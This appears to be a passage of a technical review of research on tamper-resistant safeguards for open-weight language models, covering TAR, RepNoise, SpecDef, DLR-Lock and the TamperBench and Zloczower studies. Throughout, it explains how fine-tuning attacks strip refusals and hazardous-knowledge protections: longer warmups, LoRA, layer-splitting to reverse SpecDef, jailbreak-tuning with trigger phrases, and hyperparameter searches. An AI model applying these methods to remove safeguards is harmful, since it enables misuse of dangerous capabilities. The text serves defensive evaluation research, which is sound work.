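perplexity = exp(−(1/T) · Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁))

where p is the probability that GPT-2 gives to each token in turn. A perplexity of 4 means that GPT-2 was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Answers from the undefended model had a perplexity of 3.8, compared with 5.0 for the first TAR model and 16.4 for the second. Those figures are for the format in which the second model did best. In three other prompt formats, its perplexity was between 45 and 92, while the undefended model never went above 6.0.

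The second model, which Tamirisa and colleagues had trained on cleaner data, was an improvement in one respect, because its WMDP-Bio score no longer rose when the prompt format changed. But it did worse on harmless biology, possibly because the cleaning had removed many biology texts from the data meant to preserve the model's ordinary abilities.

General ability fell much further than the original paper suggested. Qi and colleagues ran the second TAR model and the undefended model on seven common tests, including these four:

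| Test | Undefended | TAR |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 65.7% | 55.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 56.1% | 24.9% |
| HumanEval (short programming tasks) | 54.7% | 21.1% |

The damage looks mild on MMLU because the scoring program only compares the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and takes the highest, so the model never has to write a sentence. In GSM8K it has to work through a problem and put the answer in a set format, and there the TAR model often produced nonsense. Tamirisa and colleagues had used only the unrelated parts of MMLU to measure what their knowledge safeguards preserved, so they couldn't detect the loss of fluent writing or the damage to ordinary biology.

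For these scores, Qi and colleagues tested each model with and without a special token that marks the beginning of a text and kept the higher result. With the token, the TAR model scored 0.1% on GSM8K and 0% on HumanEval, while the undefended model's scores hardly changed.

TAR also weakened Llama-3-8B-Instruct's existing refusals. Compliance rose from 22.2% to 32.2% on SORRY-Bench, a set of 450 harmful requests, and from 4.3% to 18.8% on HEX-PHI. The first TAR model complied with 58.3% of requests on SORRY-Bench and 29.9% on HEX-PHI. Qi and colleagues suggest that the extra training may have made the model forget some of its earlier refusal training, as fine-tuning often does. A developer who released this model to limit one danger would have increased another, and would not have detected the increase by testing on WMDP-Bio.

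### How an average hid the attacks that worked

The TAR preprint's main result for biosecurity was an average over 28 attacks (called "adversaries" in the preprint). Qi and colleagues point out that these were variations on ordinary fine-tuning rather than 28 independent methods. Twenty used the same dataset and differed in settings such as learning rate, optimizer and batch size. Only two used LoRA, the most effective method, which broke the defense, so it had a weight of one fourteenth in the average.

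A calculation with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose 26 attacks leave accuracy at 25% and two raise it to 60%. The average is

(26 × 25 + 2 × 60) / 28 = 27.5%

which looks like a nearly perfect defense. An attacker would use one of the two attacks that work and end up with a model that scores 60%. If the tester added another 28 failed variations of full training, the average would fall to 26.3%, although the defense would be no stronger.

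Grouping similar attacks before averaging can reduce the problem. With the same invented numbers, full training averages 25% and LoRA averages 60%, so weighting the two groups equally gives 42.5%. Qi and colleagues recommend accounting for such clusters, but they consider the worst result more important for a claim about security. In this example, the worst result is 60% regardless of how the attacks are grouped.

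Averaging over seeds, as the revised TAR paper does, can hide a successful attack in the same way. Three runs of each of 26 attacks make 78 runs. If 77 ended at 25% and one at 60%, the overall average would be 25.4%.

The average over TAR's 28 attacks also does not measure average-case safety, because the attacks were not chosen to represent the training that ordinary users do. The maximum can only rise as the tester makes more attempts, so it means little unless the tester also reports how many runs it took to find. A defense that fails once in five runs is much weaker than one that fails once in five thousand.

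### The case for the defenders

The original results were honest measurements. Qi and colleagues found that the published scores for both defenses fell within the range of their own five runs, and they could reproduce RepNoise's figures by turning shuffling off again. They consulted both original teams while preparing the re-test, and researchers from each gave feedback on the manuscript. But each published score was one result from a wide range of possible results, and both teams had drawn conclusions about the whole range from it.

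The TAR and RepNoise teams had also disclosed some of the failures, including TAR's under LoRA and RepNoise's with a different seed. Qi and colleagues object that the TAR paper gave the LoRA result too little weight in its claims about security. TAR's threat model allows the attacker to use LoRA, so a successful LoRA attack is a failure of the defense. The revised TAR paper is milder on this point than the preprint and describes TAR's robustness to methods such as LoRA as "varying".

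TAR did make some attacks harder. Two of the three original attacks remained unreliable when Qi and colleagues ran them with TAR's own code. In the revised paper's comparison, WMDP-Bio accuracy after 26 attacks averaged 35.2% for TAR and 61.3% to 66.0% for four other ways of suppressing the knowledge. These averages have the faults described above, but the choice of attacks alone is unlikely to explain a gap of at least 26 points, since all five methods were tested against the same attacks.

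*Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Zhang, 2025), an MIT graduate thesis, independently tested TAR against both full and parameter-efficient fine-tuning and reached a similar conclusion. Models with TAR resisted tampering better than models without a safeguard, but the same attack could succeed from one initialization and fail from another. Zhang considers this a critical security risk because a single success is enough for misuse.

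If an attack works once in four tries, the attacker needs four runs on average, so the defense quadruples the compute required. This holds only if no reliable attack needs about as much compute as a single try. The longer warmup worked consistently and took only as much compute as one ordinary run, so an attacker who knew about it would avoid almost all of the extra compute.

The evidence for RepNoise is weaker. In their own test of refusals, Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned several models, including RepNoise, on 541 conversations in which the assistant complies with harmful requests. After five such attacks, jailbreak prompts succeeded 74.5% of the time against the RepNoise model, compared with 72.5% against Llama-3-8B-Instruct with ordinary refusal training. The comparison is imperfect because the RepNoise model was built on the older Llama-2-7B. The attack data also came from outside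 BeaverTails, and RepNoise is known to be weak against such data.

In their reply to the re-test, Tamirisa and colleagues reduced their claim for TAR to resisting 500 steps of fine-tuning. The re-test does not directly contradict this, because all its attacks on TAR ran for 1,000 steps. However, the revised list of attacks still has no warmup longer than 30 steps. It includes a schedule that repeatedly lowers and raises the learning rate, but not the 100-step warmup followed by a single decay that had worked so reliably. Neither paper reports the model's WMDP-Bio accuracy after 500 steps of that attack, so the revised claim is untested against the schedule most likely to break it.

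## Why can a small change in training settings undo a defense?

A fine-tuning attack can fail because the training run goes wrong, even though the model could still learn the blocked material. Settings that fix the run will then make the defense seem to disappear. The explanations below are based on experiments with hazardous knowledge, refusals and ordinary text in language models, and on a few small mathematical problems. None of the experiments involves backdoors.

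### Failed optimization in TAR

Qi and colleagues chose their gentler schedule because the attacker's loss rose sharply early in training. Their plots show that this rise coincided with extremely large gradients. With the 100-step warmup, most of the rise disappeared, and the loss then fell smoothly to zero. Qi and colleagues suspect that the large gradients cause oversized updates, which damage the model before it can learn much, and that TAR's effectiveness may depend on this instability.

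This is better evidence than a coincidence between two curves, because the warmup might not have helped. The learning rate decay after the warmup may also have helped the attack, but it cannot explain why the early rise disappeared, because the decay starts only at step 100.

A huge gradient does not by itself produce a huge step in these attacks, because they all used AdamW, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. On the first step, almost every weight moves by the full learning rate, however large its gradient is. At TAR's attack rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, a model with 8 billion weights moves a total distance of about 1.8 (2 × 10⁻⁵ × √(8 × 10⁹)). At a hundredth of that rate, early in a long warmup, it moves 0.018. The trouble may instead be that the loss around TAR's released weights curves so steeply that steps of normal size overshoot. The plots fit both this explanation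 and the one based on huge gradients.

An attacker can avoid the problem without knowing anything about TAR, because warmup and gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient longer than a set limit, are both routine. Zloczower and colleagues used both in their attacks on other defenses, with a warmup of 337 steps.

### Steep and flat directions

Overshooting is easiest to see with a single weight. Suppose the loss is

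L(w) = (a/2) · w²

which is lowest at w = 0, with a setting how sharply the curve bends. The gradient is a · w, so a step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

w ← w − η · a · w = (1 − ηa) · w

With a = 100 and a start at w = 1, three learning rates give very different results:

| Learning rate | Each step multiplies w by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −4 | w goes 1, −4, 16, −64 and diverges |
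| 0.001 | 0.9 | w shrinks a hundredfold in about 44 steps |
| 0.01 | 0 | w reaches zero in one step |

Any rate above 2/a, here 0.02, diverges. Someone who tried only 0.05 might conclude that this loss resists training.

With a second weight u of curvature 1, the loss becomes 50w² + ½u². At a learning rate of 0.01, w still reaches zero in one step, but u shrinks by only 1% per step and takes about 460 steps to shrink a hundredfold. A rate of 1 would bring u to zero in one step but multiply w by −99. Even the best single rate, about 0.0198, takes some 230 steps to shrink both weights a hundredfold. The steep direction limits the learning rate, which slows progress along the flat direction. The ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, here 100, is the condition number, and a problem with a large one is called ill-conditioned.

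Separate learning rates of 0.01 for w and 1 for u solve this example immediately. AdamW does something similar by scaling each weight's step separately, but this helps less when the steep direction is a mixture of many weights, because AdamW doesn't scale combinations of weights.

In *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) tested the effect on a slightly larger problem, in which two 64 × 64 matrices have to multiply to a target matrix. They divided one matrix by 100 and multiplied the other by 100. This left the product unchanged but raised their lower bound on the condition number by a factor of 10⁸, because the bound grows with the fourth power of the scaling factor. Plain gradient descent then diverged at two of three learning rates and, at the third, stalled at a loss orders of magnitude too high. Adam, the optimizer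 on which AdamW is based, converged at all three, though more slowly than before the rescaling. A defender who tested the rescaling only with plain gradient descent would have thought that it worked.

### Making a model hard to train on purpose

Domenic Rosati, who also led the work on RepNoise, later studied whether a defender can use ill-conditioning deliberately, in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026). The team calls such defenses convergence-rate control because they increase the number of steps fine-tuning needs. They consider three ways to do this. The first is to trap the attacker in a region with high loss and no downhill path, but such regions are rare in large networks and hard to find. The second is to move the released weights far from any harmful ones, but this has not worked well either, since a pretrained model usually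 needs only small changes to learn a new task. They therefore chose the third, increasing the curvature.

For a smooth, bowl-shaped loss, the best known method that uses only gradients is guaranteed to come within ε of the minimum after

k ≥ √(2L · d² / ε) − 1

steps, where d is the distance to the minimum and L is a limit on how fast the gradient can change, which is at least as large as the steepest curvature. Raising L by a factor of 10,000 raises this number about a hundredfold. The guarantee covers a whole class of losses, though, so a larger L doesn't prove that any particular fine-tuning run will be slow.

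The next step in the argument links curvature to the weights. A weight matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are its singular values. Rosati and colleagues prove that the largest curvature of the loss is at least

σ(A) · σ₁(B) · σ(C) · cos θ₁ · cos θ₂

where B is a chosen weight matrix, σ₁(B) is its largest singular value, A and C stand for the effects of other parts of the network, and the angles measure how well the three line up. A defender who increases σ₁(B) can therefore force the curvature up, unless the angles are close to 90 degrees and the bound becomes too weak to matter.

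SpecDef, the method of Rosati and colleagues, multiplies the largest singular values of a few layers by a factor α and inserts extra layers that cancel the change. As a one-weight example, suppose a layer computes y = 2x. The defender replaces it with y = p · q · x, where q = 20,000 and p = 0.0001, so the output is the same. With x = 1 and the loss ½(y − t)², where t is the target output, the curvature for the original weight is 1, so training is stable at learning rates below 2. The curvature for p is q², or 4 × 10⁸, so its learning rate has to stay below 5 × 10⁻⁹. Rates that low have practically no effect in a real model. Rosati and colleagues report that many language models learn nothing at rates below 10⁻⁶.

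### What SpecDef achieved, and how to undo it

Before testing SpecDef, Rosati and colleagues compared ten earlier defenses by training versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on hazardous biology. They counted the steps each model needed to exceed 60% accuracy on WMDP-Bio, using AdamW at several learning rates. These are averages over three seeds:

| Model | Rate 10⁻⁶ | Rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Rate 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
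| Undefended | 93 steps | 30 steps | 20 steps |
| RepNoise | Only 46.8% after 510 steps | 40 steps | 30 steps |
| TAR | Only 30.7% after 510 steps | 126 steps | 66 steps |

The undefended model was more accurate before training, at 48.2% compared with 29.0% for TAR. Even so, TAR seems almost unbreakable at the lowest learning rate and fails within 130 steps at a rate five times higher. In the earlier re-test, a gentler start had helped the attacker. Both results are possible if an attack works only within a certain range of step sizes, as in the one-weight example, but neither experiment measured the curvature to confirm this.

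SpecDef did much better in the same test. With α = 10,000, every run at all five learning rates diverged within about ten steps, and accuracy was no better than guessing. Rosati and colleagues count a run as diverged once the model's perplexity doubles. Before any attack, the defended model's scores on ordinary benchmarks changed by at most one point, even with α at a billion.

The results for harmful requests were less consistent. With α = 10,000 and the lowest learning rate, the harmfulness score reached 0.62 after an average of 13 steps, compared with 293 steps for the undefended model. However, at least one of the three runs counted as diverged. Only α = 1,000,000 made every run diverge at every learning rate. A moderate α can help the attacker because it makes small changes to the weights affect the output much more. In the one-number version, changing p by one millionth changes the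 output by 0.02.

An obvious countermeasure is an optimizer that estimates the curvature and adjusts its steps accordingly. Rosati and colleagues tried three such optimizers, Sophia, Muon and AdaHessian, which easily broke earlier defenses but not SpecDef. Muon, the most successful, still diverged in every run once α reached 100,000.

None of this protects SpecDef from someone who inspects the weights. An attacker can multiply each altered matrix by the inserted layer next to it and recover the original, just as 20,000 × 0.0001 gives back 2. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this. They did not try to hide the change because they had found a general attack that would work even if it were hidden. The attacker can split each layer into k layers, which reduces the largest singular value in any layer from M to the k-th root of M. If M is one million and k is 3, the largest singular value falls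 to 100, though the model grows in proportion to k.

They tested the attack on one altered layer of an 8-billion-parameter model. One added layer restored training when α was 10⁵, two when it was 10⁶, and three when it was 10⁹. When they altered all the layers of a 360-million-parameter model, the attacker had to enlarge it by about four times for α = 10⁵ and ten times for α = 10⁷. In the slowest case, a training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7.

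Rosati and colleagues also prove that, under standard assumptions about the data and the network, changing the weight matrices is the only way to raise the curvature without limit while leaving the model's behavior unchanged. They conclude that convergence-rate control cannot guarantee security against a capable attacker. Such control may still prevent accidental damage, but SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning. The proof doesn't establish that TAR and RepNoise work by raising curvature, since both change the model's behavior.

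Because rescaling is easily reversed, a defender might instead try to train the model into an ill-conditioned state. Sakamoto and colleagues tried this with a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. They rewarded high curvature and penalized changes in the network's outputs, using three learning rates and 29 settings for the balance between reward and penalty. No run achieved high curvature while keeping the outputs unchanged, although rescaling shows that such weights exist. They call the approach self-defeating because the defender has to rely on optimization to find weights that resist optimization. The experiment is too small to rule out success in a language model.

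### Protection that covers only part of the path

An attack can also succeed because it runs longer than the defender planned for. Zloczower and colleagues describe one possible mechanism, in which the model sits on a nearly flat stretch of the harmful loss. The first training steps barely lower the loss, but they move the weights toward a steeper stretch, where it falls quickly.

On a flat stretch of the loss surface, the choice of optimizer matters again. If the gradient is a hundredth of its usual size, plain gradient descent takes steps a hundredth as long. AdamW divides the gradient by its recent size, so it can cross at nearly normal speed if the gradient's direction stays consistent across batches. A defense that mainly shrinks the harmful gradient, as Booster does, could look stronger against plain gradient descent than against AdamW.

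The evidence for this mechanism is indirect. TAR's protection outlasted the 64 steps that its developers simulated, but became erratic after about 500. Zloczower and colleagues ran 72 longer attacks on defended models, each with a single seed, and every attack left the model more harmful than it was at release. But harmfulness usually rose over the same range of training as in the undefended model, so if the defended models did start on a flat stretch, most of them left it quickly. Zloczower and colleagues recorded harmfulness and capability during the attacks, but a more direct test would also record how far the weights moved and check whether different attacks begin to succeed at a similar distance.

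### What LoRA changes

LoRA restricts the directions in which an attack can change the weights, which can help or hinder the attacker. In the example with two weights, if the attacker freezes the steep weight, w, and trains only u, the learning rate can now be 1 and a single step is enough. But if the harmful behavior depends on w, the attack cannot succeed at any learning rate.

LoRA may have succeeded against TAR because it avoids the steep directions that destabilize full training, or because TAR's biosecurity training never included a simulated LoRA attack. The published results don't distinguish between these explanations, and there may be others. LoRA doesn't always avoid steep directions, since it also diverged against SpecDef on a 20-billion-parameter model when α was 10,000.

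Sakamoto and colleagues, at Apple, tested LoRA against their own defense, DLR-Lock, which is designed to make any fine-tuning require more computing resources. Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward block, which processes every token separately. DLR-Lock replaces this block with a chain of about 140 thin layers and trains the chain to give the same outputs. A user who only runs the model can discard each intermediate result after use, but training needs those results to compute the gradient, so the memory required for training grows with the length of the chain.

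Freezing the chain does not remove this overhead, because the gradient still has to pass through it to reach trainable weights in earlier layers. Sakamoto and colleagues attacked a 600-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia text. They added LoRA matrices to the attention part of each layer, which combines information from different tokens, and froze everything else. At the batch size of their main experiments, the attack ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte processor unless it discarded intermediate results and recomputed them later.

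They tried five learning rates for LoRA and compared the lowest loss with the results of full training:

| Model and attack | Lowest loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unlocked, full training | 2.337 | 10.4 |
| Locked, full training | 2.499 | 12.2 |
| Locked, LoRA | 2.638 | 14.0 |

LoRA did not get around the lock, but the table has no row for LoRA on the unlocked model. LoRA on the attention weights alone may learn less than full training in any model, so the lock may not cause all of the gap between 2.337 and 2.638.

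Sakamoto and colleagues also tried keeping the learning rate constant after warmup instead of lowering it. At the two rates where the locked model trained stably at first, its best loss was still 0.14 to 0.16 worse than the unlocked model's, about the same as before. The gap also stayed the same in a version that replaced each block with one layer instead of a long chain. It therefore comes from the mismatch between the new blocks and the rest of the model, and better training settings might reduce it. The defense's other effect, extra memory use, comes from the length of the chain, and no learning rate will remove it.

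The instability varied between models. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, the smallest locked model diverged, but a larger one, with 1.7 billion parameters, recovered from a brief jump in the loss and did better than at any lower rate.

An attacker can also train ordinary blocks to imitate the locked ones, then fine-tune the recovered model. In Sakamoto and colleagues' tests, this took about 50 times as much computing as one fine-tuning run. They consider it the most important attack because one person could do the computing and share the result. All these figures come from the defense's own developers. Most of their tests use ordinary text. They also trained locked models on harmful answers, but measured only the loss, not whether the models' own answers became harmful.

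### The comparison with obfuscated gradients

TAR's early instability resembles the obfuscated gradients that Athalye and colleagues found in defenses against adversarial examples. In both cases the standard attack failed for numerical reasons, and an attacker who understood why could fix the attack without a fundamentally new method. Rosati and colleagues cite Athalye's work when they reject deliberately noisy gradients as a defense, though they later suggest that obfuscation might make their attack on SpecDef require more compute.

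But some defenses against fine-tuning, such as SpecDef and DLR-Lock, leave the attacker's gradients correct. The attacker instead has trouble choosing a workable step or getting enough compute. Substituting a better gradient, as Athalye and colleagues did, would not help with either.

Even a perfect defense could also achieve less against fine-tuning than against adversarial examples. An adversarial example must stay within a set distance of the original image, and a classifier could in principle have no adversarial examples within that distance. An attacker who fine-tunes a model can move the weights any distance. Harmful weights always exist somewhere, if only because the attacker could train a new model from scratch, so a defense can only make them harder to reach.

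## Do newer defenses hold against a wider search or longer training?

If a defense can only make harmful weights harder to reach, its value depends on how many configurations an attacker has to try and how long each run has to last. Two studies from 2026 measured these separately. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) searched for the most damaging settings for each attack and model, while Zloczower and colleagues (2026) kept most settings fixed and trained for longer. Both concern refusals in language models, and neither tests whether a purified model relearns its backdoor.

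### How TamperBench searches

TamperBench is a collection of attacks, defenses and tests that researchers can run under the same conditions on any open-weight model. Hossain and colleagues applied it to 21 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, from families such as Llama, Qwen and Mistral. Some were base models, which are trained only to continue text, others had been trained to follow instructions, and a few had an added defense.

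They tampered with each model in nine ways. Three are plain harmful fine-tuning: full-parameter training, LoRA, and training on a French translation of the harmful examples. Three more are jailbreak-tuning, which adds a particular phrase or framing to the harmful requests in the training data so that the model learns to comply when that phrase or framing appears. Two imitate an ordinary user by fine-tuning on harmless text from books, with and without LoRA. The last adjusts artificial vectors in the prompt, rather than the weights, until the model complies.

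One form of jailbreak-tuning plants a backdoor triggered by a fixed sentence. The attacker uses the backdoor to get around the model's refusals, so the attack's success has no bearing on whether purification can remove a backdoor.

For each of the eight fine-tuning attacks, a search program ran 40 trials per model, or 6,720 in all. In each trial, the program picked settings such as the learning rate, schedule, number of steps and prompt format, attacked the model and scored the result. It used Bayesian optimization, which chooses the next settings based on the scores so far. Hossain and colleagues used fixed settings for the attack on prompt vectors, because it takes several times as much compute as a fine-tuning attack.

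The harmfulness measure is the StrongREJECT score. A judge, itself a language model, decides whether an answer is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is. With both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the standard formula is

score = (1 − refusal) · (specificity + convincingness) / 2

where refusal is 1 if the model refused and 0 if it complied. A compliant answer with ratings of 0.75 and 0.25 scores 0.5, and compliant nonsense scores 0.

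After the 40 trials, Hossain and colleagues discarded every trial that lowered the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro by more than 10%, then reported the highest remaining harmfulness score. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with up to ten answer options per question. The cap matters because the model with the highest harmfulness score is sometimes useless. Without the cap, the highest-scoring full-parameter attack on Qwen3-8B lowered the model's accuracy by about 41 points.

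The search program maximized only harmfulness, and Hossain and colleagues applied the cap afterwards. Some of the 40 trials may therefore have tested settings that wreck the model, and a search that applied the cap from the start might find more harmful attacks. The cap is also imprecise because they used only 140 MMLU-Pro questions to save computing. With that many questions, an accuracy of 45% has a standard error of about four points.

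Forty trials are many more than a defense paper usually includes for one attack, but they can still miss a rare weakness. If 5% of the configurations in the search space break a defense, 40 random trials have an 87% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). If only 1% do, the chance falls to 33%. Bayesian optimization should do better than random sampling when effective attack settings lie near one another. But the search did not vary the warmup length or the random seed, both of which mattered greatly in the re-test of TAR.

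### Results for the 21 models

With the cap in place, every model had a worst-case StrongREJECT score above 0.74. This includes the models with added defenses.

Averages over the malicious attacks differed more between models, though not always because of their safety training. These are scores from a smaller judge model that Hossain and colleagues used as a check:

| Model | Base version | Post-trained version |
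|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.72 | 0.69 |

Hossain and colleagues traced the Llama result to answer quality in an earlier version of the benchmark, which showed the same pattern. The two kinds of Llama model refused about equally often after an attack, but the instruction-tuned ones wrote more specific and convincing harmful answers. A model that hardly ever refuses can therefore still get a low StrongREJECT score because its answers are vague or unconvincing.

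That possibility complicates the good results for TAR. Hossain and colleagues used the TAR weights that Tamirisa and colleagues had released. TAR's worst-case score was 0.12 lower than that of the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the smaller judge's average score over malicious attacks was 0.41 for TAR and 0.76 for the undefended model. However, before any attack, the TAR model's MMLU-Pro accuracy was only about 0.18, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model and about 0.10 for guessing among ten options.

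Part of this loss comes from answer format. The TAR model failed to give a letter in 22% of its answers, often writing out the chosen option instead, and the scoring program marked these wrong. When a language model that could see the options graded the answers, accuracy rose to 24%. The other defended models with developer-released weights scored at least 40%. The remaining gap is a real loss of ability, which probably also explains some of TAR's low harmfulness. To separate the effect of lost ability from that of refusal, one would need to compare refusal rates with the specificity and convincingness ratings for each attack.

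Contrastive representation learning (CRL) trains the model to give all harmful prompts similar internal activations, so that it can't tell them apart well enough to answer in detail. In an earlier version of the *TamperBench* benchmark, CRL reduced average harmfulness under malicious attacks by 0.25 but worst-case harmfulness by only 0.01. *TamperBench*, in its ICLR 2026 abstract, calls the method Triplet and describes it as often the most robust defense and the one that best preserves capability.

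Hossain and colleagues then made the attacks stronger. The earlier harmful fine-tuning runs used 64 examples, and the earlier jailbreak-tuning runs mixed 2% harmful examples into harmless text, as an attacker would to get past a company's data filter. An attacker with open weights faces no such filter. The current version uses 1,350 examples for each attack, and in the malicious attacks all of them are harmful. It also raises the maximum number of steps from 512 to 1,024.

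Under these attacks, CRL's average is 0.70 and the undefended model's is 0.76. The 0.25 came from a different judge, so the size of the fall is uncertain, but CRL no longer stands out. TAR's advantage in the worst case also shrank, from 0.21 to 0.12. Several things changed at once, so the comparison can't show which mattered most. It does show that defenses can rank differently under stronger attacks than under weak ones, even when the same team runs both tests.

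CRL's developers designed it to resist manipulated prompts and embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens inside the model), so its weak resistance to fine-tuning doesn't contradict their claim.

### Seven defenses rebuilt from scratch

Released weights allow a test of only one instance of a defense. Hossain and colleagues therefore also wrote or adapted code for seven defenses, so that others could apply them to new models. They checked each copy, usually against an attack like those in the original paper:

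| Defense | Approach | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Booster | Limits how much one harmful training step can achieve | Harmfulness after a LoRA attack fell from 0.18 to 0.03 |
| CRL | Makes harmful prompts hard to tell apart internally | Success of a prompt attack fell from 15% to 5% |
| CTRL | Rewrites training data so that the model finds it less surprising | Harmfulness after a LoRA attack fell from 0.58 to 0.37 |
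| RSN-Tune | Retrains only the neurons linked to safety | No measurable protection, with the original code either |
| SDD | Ties harmful training to a loss of general ability | Held against 10 harmful examples; 50 or 100 damaged the model |
| T-Vaccine | Trains refusals while disturbing selected layers | 7% harmful answers after training on data that was 10% harmful |
| TAR | Simulates attacks during training | Average harmfulness after five attacks was 0.717 instead of 0.760 |

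These checks confirm that most of the copies have some effect, but they are much easier to pass than the 40-trial search. The Booster check, for example, used an attack that left even the undefended model at 0.18.

The copies of CTRL and T-Vaccine also each lowered the MMLU-Pro accuracy of Llama-3 8B models from about 0.4 to about 0.08, no better than guessing. The model with CTRL kept repeating an answer from one of the worked examples in the prompt. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, without CTRL's rewriting step, had the same effect, so the data or the training settings probably caused it. In the T-Vaccine paper, ability was measured only after users fine-tuned the model for a task, and the model may not have been intended for use before that.

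A defense's own settings can matter as much as the attacker's. Hossain and colleagues found that SDD had little effect at the learning rate in its paper, so they used one 40 times higher. They cut CTRL's training from 50 passes through the data to five, because 50 made the model forget too much. They used default settings for much of the comparison, so a defense that performed badly might do better after tuning.

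Booster held up. Hossain and colleagues ran a 30-trial search over Booster's settings and scored each combination by how harmful the model was after a weakened attack. On Qwen3-8B, that attack left the undefended model with a harmfulness score of 0.56 and the tuned Booster model with 0.07. This is one of the largest reductions in harmfulness in either study, and it suggests that tests with default settings can underrate a defense.

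But in this search, the program first found the most effective weakened attack on the undefended model, then kept that attack's settings fixed while it tried 30 versions of Booster. The result shows that Booster can block a known attack of limited strength. A claim of durability would need a second search that tunes the attack against the resulting defense.

### Which attack settings matter

Hossain and colleagues also tested whether their attacks could be made stronger. They ran three versions of the harmful LoRA attack on an undefended Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 70 trials each. The standard version used 64 examples and the AdamW optimizer. In the second, the search program could choose AdamW, SGD (plain gradient descent on small batches) or AdaFactor. The third used AdamW with 3,000 examples.

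The wider choice of optimizers did not help. The best trials still used AdamW and combined harmfulness and accuracy about as well as before. More data raised the strongest trials to a StrongREJECT score of around 0.7 at comparable accuracy, although some trials with more data lost capability.

The finding on optimizers applies to a model without a defense. Rosati and colleagues found that specialized optimizers such as Muon easily broke earlier defenses, but Hossain and colleagues tested no optimizers of this kind. Adding two optimizers also left fewer trials for each, because the total was fixed at 70. The result supports AdamW as a reasonable default, but a tester should still try other optimizers on a defended model, particularly if the defense works by making the loss hard to reduce.

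The kind of data mattered as well as the amount. In the earlier version of the benchmark, jailbreak-tuning usually raised harmfulness the most, although 98% of its training text was harmless. LoRA also matched or beat full-parameter training there on 14 of 21 models, with a similar loss of accuracy and less computation. A defense paper that reports only full-parameter attacks, or only plain harmful examples, has probably left out the attacks most likely to succeed.

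Benign fine-tuning also tended to raise harmfulness, but by less, and the amount varied by model. In the earlier version, the average harmfulness score for benign fine-tuning was 0.34 for Qwen3-8B and between 0.41 and 0.62 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama models. A safeguard might therefore protect ordinary users fairly well on one model but not on another.

### What happens over 3,375 steps

The longest attack in TamperBench's search runs for 1,024 steps. Zloczower and colleagues trained for more than three times as long and measured the model during training.

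Zloczower and colleagues applied six defenses (Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD) to each of four models: Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B-β. VAA (vulnerability-aware alignment) identifies the refusals a model forgets most easily under harmful fine-tuning, then trains harder on them while perturbing the weights. For four of the defenses, the researchers chose settings that balanced low harmfulness and high capability well, so poor tuning is a less likely explanation for any failure of those four.

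The attack trained each model with LoRA on 9,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails. Each run made three passes through the data with eight pairs per step, or 3,375 steps. Attacking each of the 24 defended models at three learning rates took 72 runs, and attacking the undefended models in the same way took another 12.

At 21 points in each run, Zloczower and colleagues had the model answer 1,000 harmful prompts that were not in the training data. They used a fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge, which grades each answer from 1 to 5. With p(g) for the probability the judge assigns to grade g, the score is

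score = Σ p(g) · (g − 1) / 4

so a judge evenly split between grades 3 and 4 gives 0.625. They also measured capability as the average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests, using 600 questions in total. Because the judge and prompts differ from those in the main results of *TamperBench*, a score of 0.5 here does not mean the same as 0.5 there.

Plotting both measures against the amount of training shows how each changes as the attack continues. A single low score at the end of an attack could mean lasting resistance or only that the tester stopped too early. Carlini and colleagues recommended a similar check for adversarial examples, doubling the number of attack steps to see whether the attack improves.

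Harmfulness rose in all 72 defended runs, by an average of 0.372, with increases ranging from 0.022 to 0.520. When Llama-2 was defended with Vaccine and trained at the highest learning rate, harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393 and capability also rose, from 0.451 to 0.537.

The defenses failed most clearly on Llama-3.1. After three passes through the data at the highest learning rate, the six defended models scored between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one scored 0.528. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error of each score is at most 0.016, so the largest difference, 0.013, is too small to count as protection. The six defenses use quite different methods, but the choice between them made no practical difference on this model.

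Zloczower and colleagues conclude that current defenses mostly delay harmful fine-tuning. The delay often seems short, since their curves show harmfulness rising during the first pass through the data in most defended runs.

But the curves don't give the exact length of the delay. Every run used a learning-rate schedule planned for 3,375 steps, with a warmup of 337, so at step 104 the learning rate was only about a third of its peak. An attacker who planned a run of 104 steps would use a shorter warmup and might get further in that time. To measure the least training that breaks a defense, a tester would have to run a separate attack for each training length.

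The runs also extended training without adding data. The model had seen all 9,000 pairs after 1,125 steps, and the later passes repeated them in the same order. A larger dataset strengthened the attack in the TamperBench experiment, so 3,375 steps on new examples might have done more damage.

### Where the defenses held

The total of 72 out of 72 counts any increase, however small, and includes one defense that held against this attack. VAA kept Zephyr's harmfulness at or below 0.069 at every checkpoint and learning rate.

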